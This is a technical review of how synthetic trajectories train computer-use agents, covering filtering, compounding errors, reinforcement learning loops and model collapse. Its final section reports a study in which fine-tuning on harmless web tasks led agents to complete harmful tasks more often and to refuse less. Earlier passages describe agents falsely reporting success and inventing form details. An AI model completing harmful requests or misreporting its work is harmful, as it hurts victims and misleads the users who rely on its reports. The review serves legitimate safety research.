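If a recording contains four scrolls in a row, the fourth becomes a training example in which the correct action after three scrolls is to scroll again. The student may learn to continue a loop instead of breaking it. Fara1.5's efficiency check is meant to keep such recordings out.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Explorer, an earlier pipeline that keeps rewriting the task as the agent works. When Wang and colleagues reimplemented it, Explorer changed the task 8.6 times per recording, and 68.3% of the recordings reached the 30-step limit without finishing. Training on this data lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's WebArena score from 8.8% to 4.4%, and that of the computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 8.9% to 5.0%. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the recordings contained mismatched tasks as well as detours, so the detours may not have caused the whole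 drop.

The *WebSTAR* results hint that students can wander more than their teachers. On tasks about the documentation site Hugging Face, the student used all 100 steps 65% of the time, compared with 28% for the teacher. He et al. attribute most failures there to running out of steps rather than wrong reasoning. But the student is also much weaker on difficult technical pages, so its training data may not be the cause.

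*OSWorld-Human* (2025) compared 16 agents with routes that people had worked out for OSWorld tasks, and found that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Most of the waiting time came from calls to the model, so every unnecessary step makes the user wait longer. The study doesn't trace the extra steps to training data.

### False success, invented details and impossible tasks

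The student learns when to stop from every trajectory that ends with a report of success. If the task was to buy a mouse and the teacher reported success with the mouse still in the cart, the student learns to treat the task as finished at that screen. The student is likely to make this mistake more often as the share of such failures in the accepted data grows, and that share depends on the judge and on the teacher's success rate.

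Filtering individual steps may not help much. *WebSTAR* instructed o4-mini to reject a final answer only if it was absolutely certain that the answer was wrong, so the filter is most lenient on the one step where a false "done" would appear. The main protection is GPT-4o's earlier judgment of the whole attempt, a check that NVIDIA's ProCUA lacks. In the *OSReward* tests, GPT-4o accepted 31% of failed attempts.

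Missing information leads to invented details. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table and the form requires a phone number. If the teacher makes one up, the training example's output contains a phone number that its input doesn't. The student can reduce its training loss only by learning to type something that looks like a phone number. If the user had supplied the number, the same click and keystrokes would have taught the student to copy it.

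Jung and colleagues' warning about tasks with missing files rests on the same mechanism, though they don't measure its effect. How often an agent would invent a detail depends on how many such examples it was trained on and what it had learned before.

Repairing or discarding impossible tasks removes the examples a student model would need to learn to say that a task can't be done, which is different from refusing a harmful request. When SynthAgent finds that a website can't do what a task requires, it simplifies the task, which makes the finished dataset cleaner but leaves these examples out. The phone version of *UIPro* (2025), an agent trained on data from many sources, has a special action for declaring a task infeasible. But if no training example uses such an action, fine-tuning makes it less likely on every screen.

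In one *GUICrafter* experiment, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model only on tasks that required a click, and it began to answer nearly everything with a click. Further training on varied, human-labeled tasks didn't fully correct this. On 148 long Mind2Web tasks, the model got 41.2% of steps right, compared with 51.3% for a model whose first training had also included typing and selecting. The two models found the right element about equally often (58.5% and 58.7%), so the difference came from choosing the wrong kind of action. An agent trained only on tasks that can be completed might similarly keep clicking when it should stop.

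### How small errors add up

If every step has an error rate of *ε*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, a task of *T* steps succeeds with probability

P = (1 − ε)^T

An agent with a 3% error rate per step completes 54% of 20-step tasks, and lowering the rate to 1% raises that to 82%. Removing a few bad steps from the training data could therefore improve results on long tasks considerably.

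But real errors are often not fatal. The teacher in *WebSTAR* made wrong or wasteful moves in more than half of its steps and still completed 69% of WebVoyager tasks. If each of those moves had been fatal, it would have completed fewer than one in a million 20-step tasks. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − ε(1 − r))^T

Learning to recover from errors can help as much as making fewer of them. An agent that errs on 3% of steps but repairs two-thirds of its errors completes 82% of 20-step tasks, the same share as an agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs none.

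An agent trained by imitation has trouble recovering from mistakes, because one mistake can take it to a screen that its teacher never showed it. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, 2010) showed that an imitator's total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

In the worst case, the student knows nothing about such screens and gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake on the first step then spoils *T* steps, a mistake on the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. If the student's error rate on the teacher's screens is *ε*, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

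εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.1 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 8.2 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the errors. If the student always returned to a familiar screen immediately, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. Ross and Bagnell's result is an upper limit, and an agent built on a capable general model will usually have some ability to handle an unfamiliar screen.

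A dataset of flawless runs has no wrong clicks for an agent to copy, but it also has no examples of what to do after one. Wang and colleagues, who collected the human recordings for *OpenCUA*, argue that earlier projects limited their models' ability to notice and correct errors by requiring every step to be right. SynthAgent risks the same problem when it deletes detours from the record. *WebSTAR* avoids this problem by leaving mistakes in the history, and its grading prompt gives a passing score to a step that corrects an earlier mistake. *WebSTAR* doesn't compare keeping the mistakes with deleting them, so the benefit of keeping them is plausible but untested.

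*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept mistakes for the same reason in data for agents that work through typed commands. In some of its recordings, a simulated user makes a series of requests and complains when something doesn't work. About 70% of these sessions contain a failure that the agent later repairs. Adding the sessions to the training data raised a score for how far an agent gets through such a series from 18.4% to 21.0%. When the simulated user had no test results to base its complaints on, the score was only 18.8%. The failures therefore seem useful mainly when the agent gets accurate feedback and corrects them, although the sessions also gave the student practice with long conversations.

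### When noise does little harm

Other experiments found much smaller effects than *WebSTAR* did. *UIPro* checked the element data behind screens from several sources and found that up to 29.0% of the data from one source was faulty. Some elements were blank or invisible, and others had invalid boxes. These faults came from the applications, not from a model. *UIPro* trained the same small model on 6.7 million examples with and without cleaning. Cleaning raised accuracy on all six grounding tests, but only by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

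In *GUICrafter*, Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in two stages and varied the share of faulty samples in the first. That stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for finding any element on a screen that it could click, type into or select. In the faulty samples, clickable elements were missing, overlapping or out of order. The second stage used about 6,800 carefully checked examples of real tasks. The table shows how often the model found the right element on Mind2Web and on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder grounding test.

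| Faulty samples in stage 1 | Mind2Web, stage 1 | Mind2Web, both stages | ScreenSpot-Pro, stage 1 | ScreenSpot-Pro, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5% | 59.1% | 24.4% | 32.9% |
| 15% | 38.1% | 58.9% | 22.0% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 36.9% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 31.8% |

After the first stage, 30% noise lowered the model's scores by 3.6 points on one test and 5.0 on the other. Training on clean data in the second stage reduced the gap to about one point. Even with the noisiest first stage, the model scored higher than one trained only on the second stage, which scored 56.4% and 30.5%. The remaining differences may be no larger than the variation between training runs. The team's main model, whose first-stage data had about 15% faulty samples, scored 60.2% on Mind2Web, higher than the noise-free model in this experiment.

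These faults are closer to the scattered mistakes that can cancel out, because a blank element in one app and a shifted box in another don't push the model toward the same wrong answer. A teacher that habitually scrolls past the answer teaches the model the same mistake each time, which may explain why filtering helped so much more in *WebSTAR*. Both noise experiments measured only grounding, so they don't show how often an agent with slightly worse grounding would fail a whole task.

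Removing failed attempts from the training data made little difference in *Terminal-Universe*. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max attempt generated command-line tasks and write automatic tests for each one. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B either on all attempts or only on those that passed. The scores are averages, with the reported spread, over six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

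| Kind of task | All attempts | Passed attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Within one project | 56.0% ± 3.3 (35,100 recordings) | 56.4% ± 2.6 (25,400) |
| Across two projects | 53.2% ± 2.1 (7,100 recordings) | 55.4% ± 2.7 (3,500) |

Without this training, the model scored 46.2%. Training therefore produced a large gain even with the failures included, and removing them helped little compared with the spread. The larger difference was on tasks across two projects, where about half of the attempts had failed. Filtering also halved the number of recordings there without lowering the score, which at least made training cheaper.

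Failed attempts may do little harm because many of their steps are good. An agent can read the right files, make a sensible change and fail a test because it missed one case. The tests may also have rejected some correct work. Command-line errors also usually appear as text that the agent can read, unlike many misplaced clicks. In *WebSTAR*, however, more than half the steps in successful attempts were poor. Whether an attempt succeeded is therefore a weak guide to the quality of its steps.

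### Human recordings that made an agent worse

Human data can also make an agent worse. Jung and colleagues report that training UI-TARS 7B on AgentNet, the human recordings from *OpenCUA*, cut its OSWorld score from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. They have an interest in this result because they make a competing dataset, but a drop this large still needs an explanation.

Jung and colleagues suggest three explanations for the model's loss of ability: AgentNet's tasks lack variety, few of them require complex work across applications, and the annotators made mistakes. The first two are weaker than they seem. In the team's own analysis of about 35,000 ProCUA trajectories, 74% also used a single application. Narrow data would also more easily explain a model's failure to improve than the loss of most of its ability. Jung and colleagues don't measure how often the annotators made mistakes, and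 the OpenCUA team had people verify every task.

Part of the drop may come from the start of training itself, since the ProCUA run also began well below the original model, at 11.7%. A new format for actions and history could disrupt a model that has learned a different one. But the model trained on ProCUA returned to its original level in about as many steps as the whole AgentNet run took. A change of format alone can't explain the difference between the two runs, unless AgentNet's format was much further from what UI-TARS had learned.

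UI-TARS may have done poorly because its training data lacked written thoughts. The OpenCUA team's own model also did very poorly after training on the recordings without them. Jung and colleagues don't say whether the version they used included the thoughts. If it didn't, UI-TARS may have learned to act without thinking first.

The recordings also differ from the test. About 18,000 of the 22,600 come from Windows and macOS, while OSWorld runs on Ubuntu. Clicks make up about 63% of AgentNet's actions and 41% of ProCUA's, which rely more on the keyboard. Jung and colleagues argue that shortcuts and typing are less fragile than clicks that must hit an exact spot. *CUA-Suite* points out that OpenCUA also reduces each recording to a few screenshots and drops the visual feedback between actions. A student might then miss, for example, that a menu opened only after the pointer had rested on it.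 None of these studies tested whether this contributed to the drop.

*Terminal-Universe* suggests a broader cause. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 existing recordings of other agents, and its average score on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. They then had Qwen3.7-Max solve the tasks recovered from those recordings, and training on its attempts raised the score to 52.1%. The team hadn't removed failures from either set, and the tasks were largely the same, so the harm came mostly from how the original agents had worked. *CUA-Master* (2026), which also trains on model-labeled data, found that stronger annotator models consistently produced larger gains.

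A model that already has good habits may lose them when it imitates a weaker or very different actor. This would also fit the *ANCHOR* experiments, where training on AgentNet recordings helped two models that could complete almost no OSWorld tasks, but slightly lowered the score of a third that could already complete 17%. UI-TARS started out even more capable than that third model, so it had more ability to lose.

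The most likely explanation is therefore that the recordings did not match what UI-TARS had already learned, and missing reasoning is plausibly the main part of that mismatch. Annotators' mistakes may also have contributed, but there is little evidence for this. A more direct test would be to have Kimi-K2.5, the model that produced the ProCUA data, carry out AgentNet's tasks, and then train UI-TARS on equal numbers of human and model recordings in the same format.

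## Can an agent become better than the model that taught it?

A student model that only imitates its teacher should at best match it. Some computer-use agents have nevertheless beaten their teachers, though mostly on narrow tests that suited the student. By 2026, developers were also training agents on the results of the agents' own attempts. The teacher's skill then limits the agent less, but the accuracy of the checks on those attempts matters more.

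### Why imitation has a ceiling

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to give a high probability to the teacher's actions. Let π_T(a | s) be the probability that the teacher takes action *a* on screen *s*, and π_S(a | s) the student's probability. The student's average loss on that screen is

−Σ π_T(a | s) · log π_S(a | s) = H(π_T) + KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

*H* measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is, and the student can't change it. *KL* measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when the two match. Training therefore pushes the student toward an exact copy of the teacher, which would succeed just as often.

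Most developers train the student only on the teacher's successful attempts, which changes what the student copies. Suppose the teacher picks the right menu in 60% of its attempts and fails in the rest. After filtering, every recording shows the right menu, so a perfect imitator would always choose it.

With filtering, the limit depends on what the teacher can do at least once. If it completes task *i* with probability *s_i* and gets *k* attempts, the share of tasks that yield at least one good recording is the average of

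1 − (1 − s_i)^k

Suppose a teacher attempts 100 invented tasks. It has a 90% chance of completing each of 50 tasks, a 40% chance on each of 30, and no chance on the other 20, so its average success rate is 57%. With four attempts at each task, it produces a good recording for about 76 of them, and more attempts can never raise that number above 80.

In practice, student models often fall well short of this limit. In *WebSTAR*, the teacher attempted each training task 16 times, and the student trained on the teacher's good steps still scored 26 points below the teacher on WebVoyager.

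A developer can also help the teacher succeed more often. *CUA-Master* saves the state of the virtual machine during an attempt. If the attempt fails, a model finds the step where it went wrong, and the program restores the last good state before that step. The agent is told what went wrong, but not how to fix it, and continues from the restored state.

For tasks that combined 40 small operations in three applications, this raised the success rate to 49.8%, from 14.6% when the agent restarted from the beginning the same number of times. For 50 operations in eight applications, the rate rose from 0% to 18.7%. The finished recording leaves out the failed parts, so the student is trained on a successful run that the recording agent could rarely complete in a single attempt.

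### Learning from its own attempts

The student's own successes can supply examples that the teacher couldn't. Microsoft's Word agent, for instance, trained on 496 tasks that it had completed after GPT-4o failed them. But this teaches the student only things it can already do some of the time.

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, and its formula doesn't refer to the teacher's actions at all. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent for phones, computers and websites from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a version of an algorithm called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Attempt *i* then receives the advantage

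A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (std(r) + ε)

where *r̄* is the average reward, std(*r*) is the standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely, even if the teacher would never have taken them.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent with a 5% chance of success would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works best after imitation has given the agent some initial skill. Zhou and colleagues keep tasks that are still too hard in a separate pool, where the agent makes only a few attempts at each. Once it begins to succeed at a task, they move that task into full training.

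The agent's performance then depends more on the checking programs. If a program accepts an empty chart, reinforcement learning makes empty charts more likely. In Alibaba's system, coding agents write these programs and test them on attempts by several models, and a model judge compares the results with the record of each attempt. The agent no longer has to copy one teacher's habits, but the checks could still miss a mistake that all these models share.

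### How three students compare with their teachers

| Student | Teacher | Test | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | WebVoyager | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | Online-Mind2Web | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | WebTailBench v1.5, final result | 40.2% | 57.4% |
| PC Agent-E | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WindowsAgentArena-V2 | 36.0% | 32.6% |
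| Microsoft's Word agent | GPT-4o without screenshots | 435 Word tasks | 71.0% | 63.0% |

Fara1.5 fits the ceiling argument. Awadallah and colleagues trained it by supervised fine-tuning alone and describe GPT-5.4's scores as an approximate upper bound for this kind of training. The student reaches 96% of its teacher's score on WebVoyager but only 70% on WebTailBench, where both models score much lower. The gap is widest on the hardest tasks, where filtering also leaves the fewest recordings.

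Part of the gap probably comes from the student's size. With the same training data, the Online-Mind2Web score rises from 57.3% with 4 billion parameters to 63.4% with 9 billion and 72.3% with 27 billion. The largest student also beats the 67% scored by the multi-agent system that taught its predecessor, Fara-7B. For a developer who relies on imitation, a better teacher is therefore one way to raise the limit on the student's performance.

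He and colleagues emphasize that PC Agent-E beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10% in relative terms, but this is a lead of about five tasks out of 141, which could easily be due to chance. The lead comes mainly from Chrome, where PC Agent-E completed about three more tasks than Claude. On Microsoft's Edge browser, it completed two fewer. With extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons for longer before acting, Claude scored 35.4%, less than one task behind PC Agent-E.

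The test conditions may also have favored the student. He and colleagues ran Claude in the simple setup they had built for PC Agent-E, which gives the model its earlier thoughts and actions but no earlier screenshots. PC Agent-E had been trained in this same format. The comparison also depends on the 30-step limit. With 50 steps, PC Agent-E fell to 31.4%, below Claude's 30-step score, because it often failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo its own work.

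PC Agent-E also learned from more than its teacher, because Claude's suggestions started from screens that people had reached. A student trained on a mix of the human recordings and Claude's own complete attempts scored only 26.9%, well below Claude. The human recordings therefore seem to have helped mostly by giving Claude good starting points.

In both cases where the student won, the teacher worked under conditions chosen for the student. In the Word comparison, GPT-4o lost without screenshots but beat the student when it had them. Such conditions can't fully explain the different results, because GPT-5.4 also worked with actions modeled on the student's, and without some abilities that the student couldn't copy, yet it stayed ahead. The Fara1.5 tests were broader, covering many live websites instead of one operating system or one program. These results support the modest claim that a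 student can match or slightly exceed its teacher in a narrow area under the student's own working conditions.

Specialization may produce larger leads. Qwen-UI-Agent has only 27 billion parameters, but it completed 82.1% of the 117 tasks in MobileWorld, a simulated phone benchmark, compared with 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The team had trained it on more than 100 physical phones and in a simulator built on MobileWorld's own software, so part of its training closely resembled the test. Its lead was smaller on more than 400 tasks on real phones, where it scored 92.2% and the best competing model scored 88.7%.

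These scores show that a small specialized agent can beat much larger general models. They don't establish that Qwen-UI-Agent surpassed its teachers, because Zhou and colleagues describe the teachers only as strong foundation models.

### Loops that choose their own next data

The pipelines of 2024 mostly ran once, from tasks to recordings to training. Alibaba's system, from July 2026, repeats the process and uses the agent's failures to decide what to generate next:

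1. Strong models list the functions of each application and the abilities that tasks should require, then write tasks and set up the software for them.
2. Agents attempt the tasks. A model judge picks out the useful parts of each attempt, including recoveries from mistakes, and the student trains on them.
3. Another model studies the student's failures. It decides whether the agent, the software, the task or the check was at fault, and groups the agent's own mistakes by cause.
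4. The most common and serious weaknesses become the goals for the next set of tasks.

For example, if the agent keeps losing track of which receipts it has entered, the next round might contain more tasks with long lists of similar items.

The judge in step 2 can pick out good steps from failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on these steps worked at least as well as fine-tuning on complete attempts that passed a checking program. They therefore save the checking programs, which are slow to build, for reinforcement learning.

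The team reports gains for the stages of training but not for each round of the loop. A stage that rewards individual actions raised overall task success by more than 7%. Success rose from 72.9% to 82.4% on a test set built around repetitive loops, and from 81.0% to 86.2% on one built around stopping too early. The training data targeted the same kinds of mistakes as these test sets.

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks then reduced false reports of success by 11.2%. In one example, the fine-tuned agent counted the charts in a file, found the expected number and stopped, although the chart was empty. After reinforcement learning, the agent reopened the file to look at the chart and fixed a problem that would have erased it. Imitation is a poor way to teach this habit of checking if the teacher's recordings usually end as soon as the work appears done.

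People still monitor the system and correct its errors, because current models couldn't run the whole loop reliably when the team tried to automate it.

*CUA-Master*, from November, brings in material from outside the loop by collecting software tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. A model called the annotator, usually stronger than the student, finds the tasks in each video and reconstructs the clicks. It then breaks the tasks into small operations and combines these into new tasks. A video about spreadsheet charts and another about email attachments could yield a task in which the agent makes a chart and emails it to a colleague.

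The team ran three rounds of fine-tuning, on 63,000, 101,000 and 115,000 tasks. Each round started from the original Qwen-3.5-27B model and used all the data collected so far, with new tasks aimed at the weaknesses found in the previous round. The team then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. The table shows the total change from the original model. WeaveBench and Agents' Last Exam let agents type commands as well as click, and OSWorld 2.0 contains longer desktop tasks than the original OSWorld.

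| Benchmark | Original model | After all training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 | 25.6 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 | 30.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 0.8 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 | 23.7 |

Scores rose over successive rounds on all four benchmarks. As fine-tuning gains on the simpler tasks leveled off, reinforcement learning added about 15 points each on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. Fine-tuning accounted for the other roughly 21 of 36 points on OSWorld 2.0, but only about 9 of 24 on Agents' Last Exam.

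The loop's own contribution is less clear. Each round both added data and targeted weaknesses, and the team doesn't compare this with adding the same number of untargeted tasks. General-purpose models also improved quickly in the same period. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.5 on OSWorld 2.0 in the same tests, about the same as CUA-Master's agent. The agent's clear advantage was on tasks that mix clicking with typed commands, especially WeaveBench, where Qwen-3.8-27B scored 14.1.

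### Can repeated training make an agent narrower?

Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models could gradually lose whatever those models seldom produce. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The output became steadily worse, and a prompt about medieval architecture eventually led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Keeping 10% of the original text in each round made the decline much smaller.

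Rare behavior is lost first. Suppose an agent uses a certain menu 1% of the time when it could. If the next dataset has 100 recordings of this situation, there is a 37% chance that the agent doesn't use the menu in any of them (0.99 to the power of 100). In that case, a student trained only on those recordings has no example of this behavior to pass on.

Filtering can narrow the data faster than chance does. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds at 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, keeping only successes reduces the hard tasks from 50% of the data to 20% in one round.

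Much depends on whether new data replaces the old data or is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) worked this out for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If *E* is the error of the first model, the error after *n* generations is

- with replacement: n · E
- with accumulation: at most (π²/6) · E, or about 1.64 · E

When data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total, so its noise adds about 1/*n*² to the squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their sum stays below a fixed limit. The formulas don't carry over directly to a computer-use agent, but accumulating data also avoided collapse in the paper's experiments with language and image models.

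*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) showed that retraining on generated data can improve a model if an outside verifier filters the data first. In the long run, however, the model moves toward the verifier's judgments, so an imperfect verifier can stop or even reverse the gains. For computer-use agents, a verifier that wrongly accepts unsaved documents, for example, could pass that error on to every later generation.

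Computer-use data is less exposed to narrowing than ordinary generated text because real software produces the screens in most pipelines, though a model may invent the task and choose the clicks. Narrowing would therefore be more likely to affect which tasks and actions appear than what the software looks like. AutoGUIWorld is an exception because an image generator draws its screens.

No study seems to have directly tested model collapse in computer-use agents, which would require training each generation only on the previous one's recordings and measuring whether rare tasks and actions disappear. *CUA-Master* is the closest to such a test. Performance still improved when each round's model served as the annotator for the next, but less than it did with stronger annotators. This suggests that a model has only limited knowledge to add to its own training data. The result doesn't show collapse,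 which was unlikely under this design because the data accumulates and every round restarts from the original model.

OS-Genesis also showed diminishing returns as its dataset grew, but it trained on a single generation of data, so this doesn't test collapse either.

The PC Agent-E results show a small sign of narrowing within one generation. OSWorld includes 30 infeasible tasks, for which the correct response is to declare failure. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did this on 86.7% of them before training, and on 63.3% after it was trained to become PC Agent-E. Its success rate on feasible tasks rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. The training may have weakened the agent's ability to recognize an impossible task. But the original model may have scored well partly because it gave up easily, as its low success rate on feasible tasks suggests. The benchmark on which PC Agent-E beat Claude contains no infeasible tasks,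 so this change couldn't lower its score there.

### Dependence on the teacher's provider

A developer who uses a commercial model as the teacher also needs permission to train on the model's output. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services to train competing AI models without approval, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar restriction. Providers revise these terms, so the wording in force when a developer generates the data matters.

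A computer-use agent can plausibly count as a competitor. Awadallah and colleagues compare Fara1.5 directly with OpenAI's Operator and report that Fara1.5 scores higher. However, Microsoft has its own agreements with OpenAI, so its use of GPT-5.4 doesn't show that other companies could do the same. The team released Fara1.5 under the MIT license, which lets others use and modify the model. It is less clear whether a provider's terms also bind people who only download a finished model or dataset, because they may never have accepted those terms.

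The dependence is also practical, because a provider can raise prices, retire a model mid-project, or hide the reasoning that a student would learn from. *CUA-Master* lists its need for strong annotators as a limitation, because they add cost and some developers may not have access to them.

Open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves, reduce this dependence. NVIDIA's ProCUA used one, Kimi-K2.5, as its teacher. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were close to the commercial models on standard desktop tasks. In the tests for *CUA-Master*, the open-weight Kimi-K3 scored 84.2 on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 86.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap with Claude was larger on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where Kimi-K3 scored 55.9 and Claude scored 64.2. Kimi-K3 is also expensive to run, since the team used six machines with eight high-end GPUs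 each. Open-weight licenses can have conditions too.

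## Does training on harmless synthetic tasks make agents less safe?

Training on harmless tasks can leave an agent more likely to carry out harmful ones, even if the data contains no mistakes. The main evidence comes from *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, in which Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to operate websites and measured how the models handled harmful requests before and after. All three completed many more harmful tasks after training, but only one clearly became less willing to refuse. Most of the increase seems to come from the models getting better at using websites.

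### Three web agents before and after training

The team started with chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained them on ordinary web tasks. To measure safety, they built WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites that includes a shop, a forum and a file-sharing site. It has 70 harmful tasks, such as buying cocaine, and 70 similar harmless ones, such as buying bananas. The harmful tasks are easy, and none needs more than four steps.

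The researchers tested each model on 63 of the harmful tasks and on the 165 ordinary tasks of WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of WebArena. A script checked the web page to determine whether the agent had completed a harmful task. It counted a response as a refusal if the response began with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
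|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.42% → 22.42% | 23.81% → 61.90% | 31.75% → 7.94% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.45% → 16.97% | 26.98% → 53.97% | 3.17% → 4.76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.03% → 7.27% | 14.29% → 57.14% | 3.17% → 12.70% |

Hahm and colleagues conclude that training makes agents more likely to execute harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. Llama's refusals did fall, from 20 tasks to 5 (the counts are inferred from the percentages), but GLM's rose from 2 to 3 and Qwen's from 2 to 8. Before training, GLM and Qwen rarely refused harmful tasks. They mostly tried them and failed, and training taught them how to succeed.

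The two effects can be separated. If an agent refuses a share *q* of harmful tasks and completes a share *c* of the rest, the share of harmful tasks it completes is

H = (1 − q) · c

For GLM, *c* rose from 28% to 57%, and for Qwen from 15% to 65%. For Llama, it rose from 35% to 67% while *q* fell. Llama would have completed about 32% of the harmful tasks if only its refusals had changed, and about 46% if only its skill had changed. Greater skill therefore accounts for more of the rise even in Llama, assuming the tasks it used to refuse were about as hard as the others.

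The cause matters to developers, though not to a victim of the harmful task. Developers can try to restore refusals, but they can't remove the skill that completes a harmful purchase without making the agent useless, because the same skill completes harmless purchases.

The evidence for lost refusals is stronger in the team's second experiment, on agents that write and run code. It used 2,085 risky tasks, such as deleting a system file. Refusals fell from 15.2% to 2.6% for Llama, from 13.7% to 1.5% for GLM and from 6.0% to 3.1% for Qwen. They also fell from 19.9% to 3.2% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, though only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o mini.

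The web results are less precise than they look, because each of the 63 tasks is worth 1.6 percentage points and the paper gives two different results for the trained Llama agent. In the main comparison, the agent completed 61.9% of the harmful tasks and refused 7.9%. In a later comparison, without any added protection, it completed 76.2% and refused none.

The web agents' instructions also included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand". This line probably lowered refusals from the start, and training may have made the models better at following it. Trained agents also answer in short commands, so they could decline by ending the task with a message that the phrase matching misses.

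### Where the training tasks came from

The web data in this experiment was probably recorded by running scripts that experts wrote, not by a language model. Hahm and colleagues took the data from *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which calls its starting data "human-labeled" and attributes it to WebArena-Lite. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *VisualAgentBench* how they made it. They wrote 40 task templates based on what each website can do, then filled in details such as product names and prices to get 1,186 tasks. Language models reworded the requests to add variety. For each template, an expert wrote a script that carried out the task on the website.

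The team chose scripts because the available models succeeded on less than 20% of WebArena tasks and people found the imitation websites hard to use efficiently. The recordings contain 9,522 steps. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) describes the public data from Qi and colleagues as 9,460 trajectories, but these are probably single steps, since the two numbers are so similar.

Hahm and colleagues probably trained on the scripted recordings rather than on attempts at the new tasks that Qi and colleagues had a model invent for reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B reached 20.6% on WebArena-Lite after fine-tuning on the recordings, and 42.4% after their full method. Hahm and colleagues' Llama agent reached 22.4%, close to the first figure.

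The web experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether model-written trajectories are dangerous. It tests the effect of training data with no harmful requests, where the right response is always to attempt the task. Some of the templates included items that don't exist, and the scripts presumably reported that they couldn't find them, but that doesn't teach an agent to decline harmful requests.

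The damage may come from how the training responses begin. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". The training responses begin with a command or a note about a page element. Fine-tuning makes these openings more likely on every screen and all others, including "I cannot", less likely. Similarly, *GUICrafter*'s click-only training produced a model that clicked when it should have typed. Recordings of people doing the same harmless tasks should have a similar effect.

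Using a model as the teacher could even make the student agent safer. GPT-5.4 refuses many harmful requests, so a pipeline that included such requests could train the student on the refusals. But most pipelines generate only ordinary tasks and keep only the attempts that complete them. If a harmful request did get in and the teacher refused it, the correctness check would probably discard the refusal as a failed attempt.

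The coding agents learned from CodeActInstruct, a dataset of model-generated recordings, and they also refused less often after training. This shows that the problem isn't limited to scripted data, but it doesn't show that model-generated data is worse. Testing that would require training one student model on human recordings and another on model-generated recordings of the same tasks, with and without added refusals. Hahm and colleagues did not run this comparison.

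### Restoring refusals without retraining

Because refusals depend so heavily on the first few words of a response, Hahm and colleagues tried making every response start with "I can't". The Llama agent then refused all the harmful tasks in WebDojo, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

The proposed remedy, PING, searches for a sentence to place at the start of the agent's response. GPT-4o writes five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The program tests each one on seven harmful and seven harmless tasks, and scores it by whether the agent refuses the harmful tasks and accepts the harmless ones. The best candidates serve as examples for the next round. The winning sentence for Llama describes an AI that helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones.

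PING raised refusals by an average of 68 points for web agents and lowered success on ordinary tasks by an average of 1.8 points. With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks and completed 9.5%. When PING's sentence came at the end of the user's request instead, Llama refused only 14%. PING was also less effective for code, where Llama refused 36% of risky tasks.

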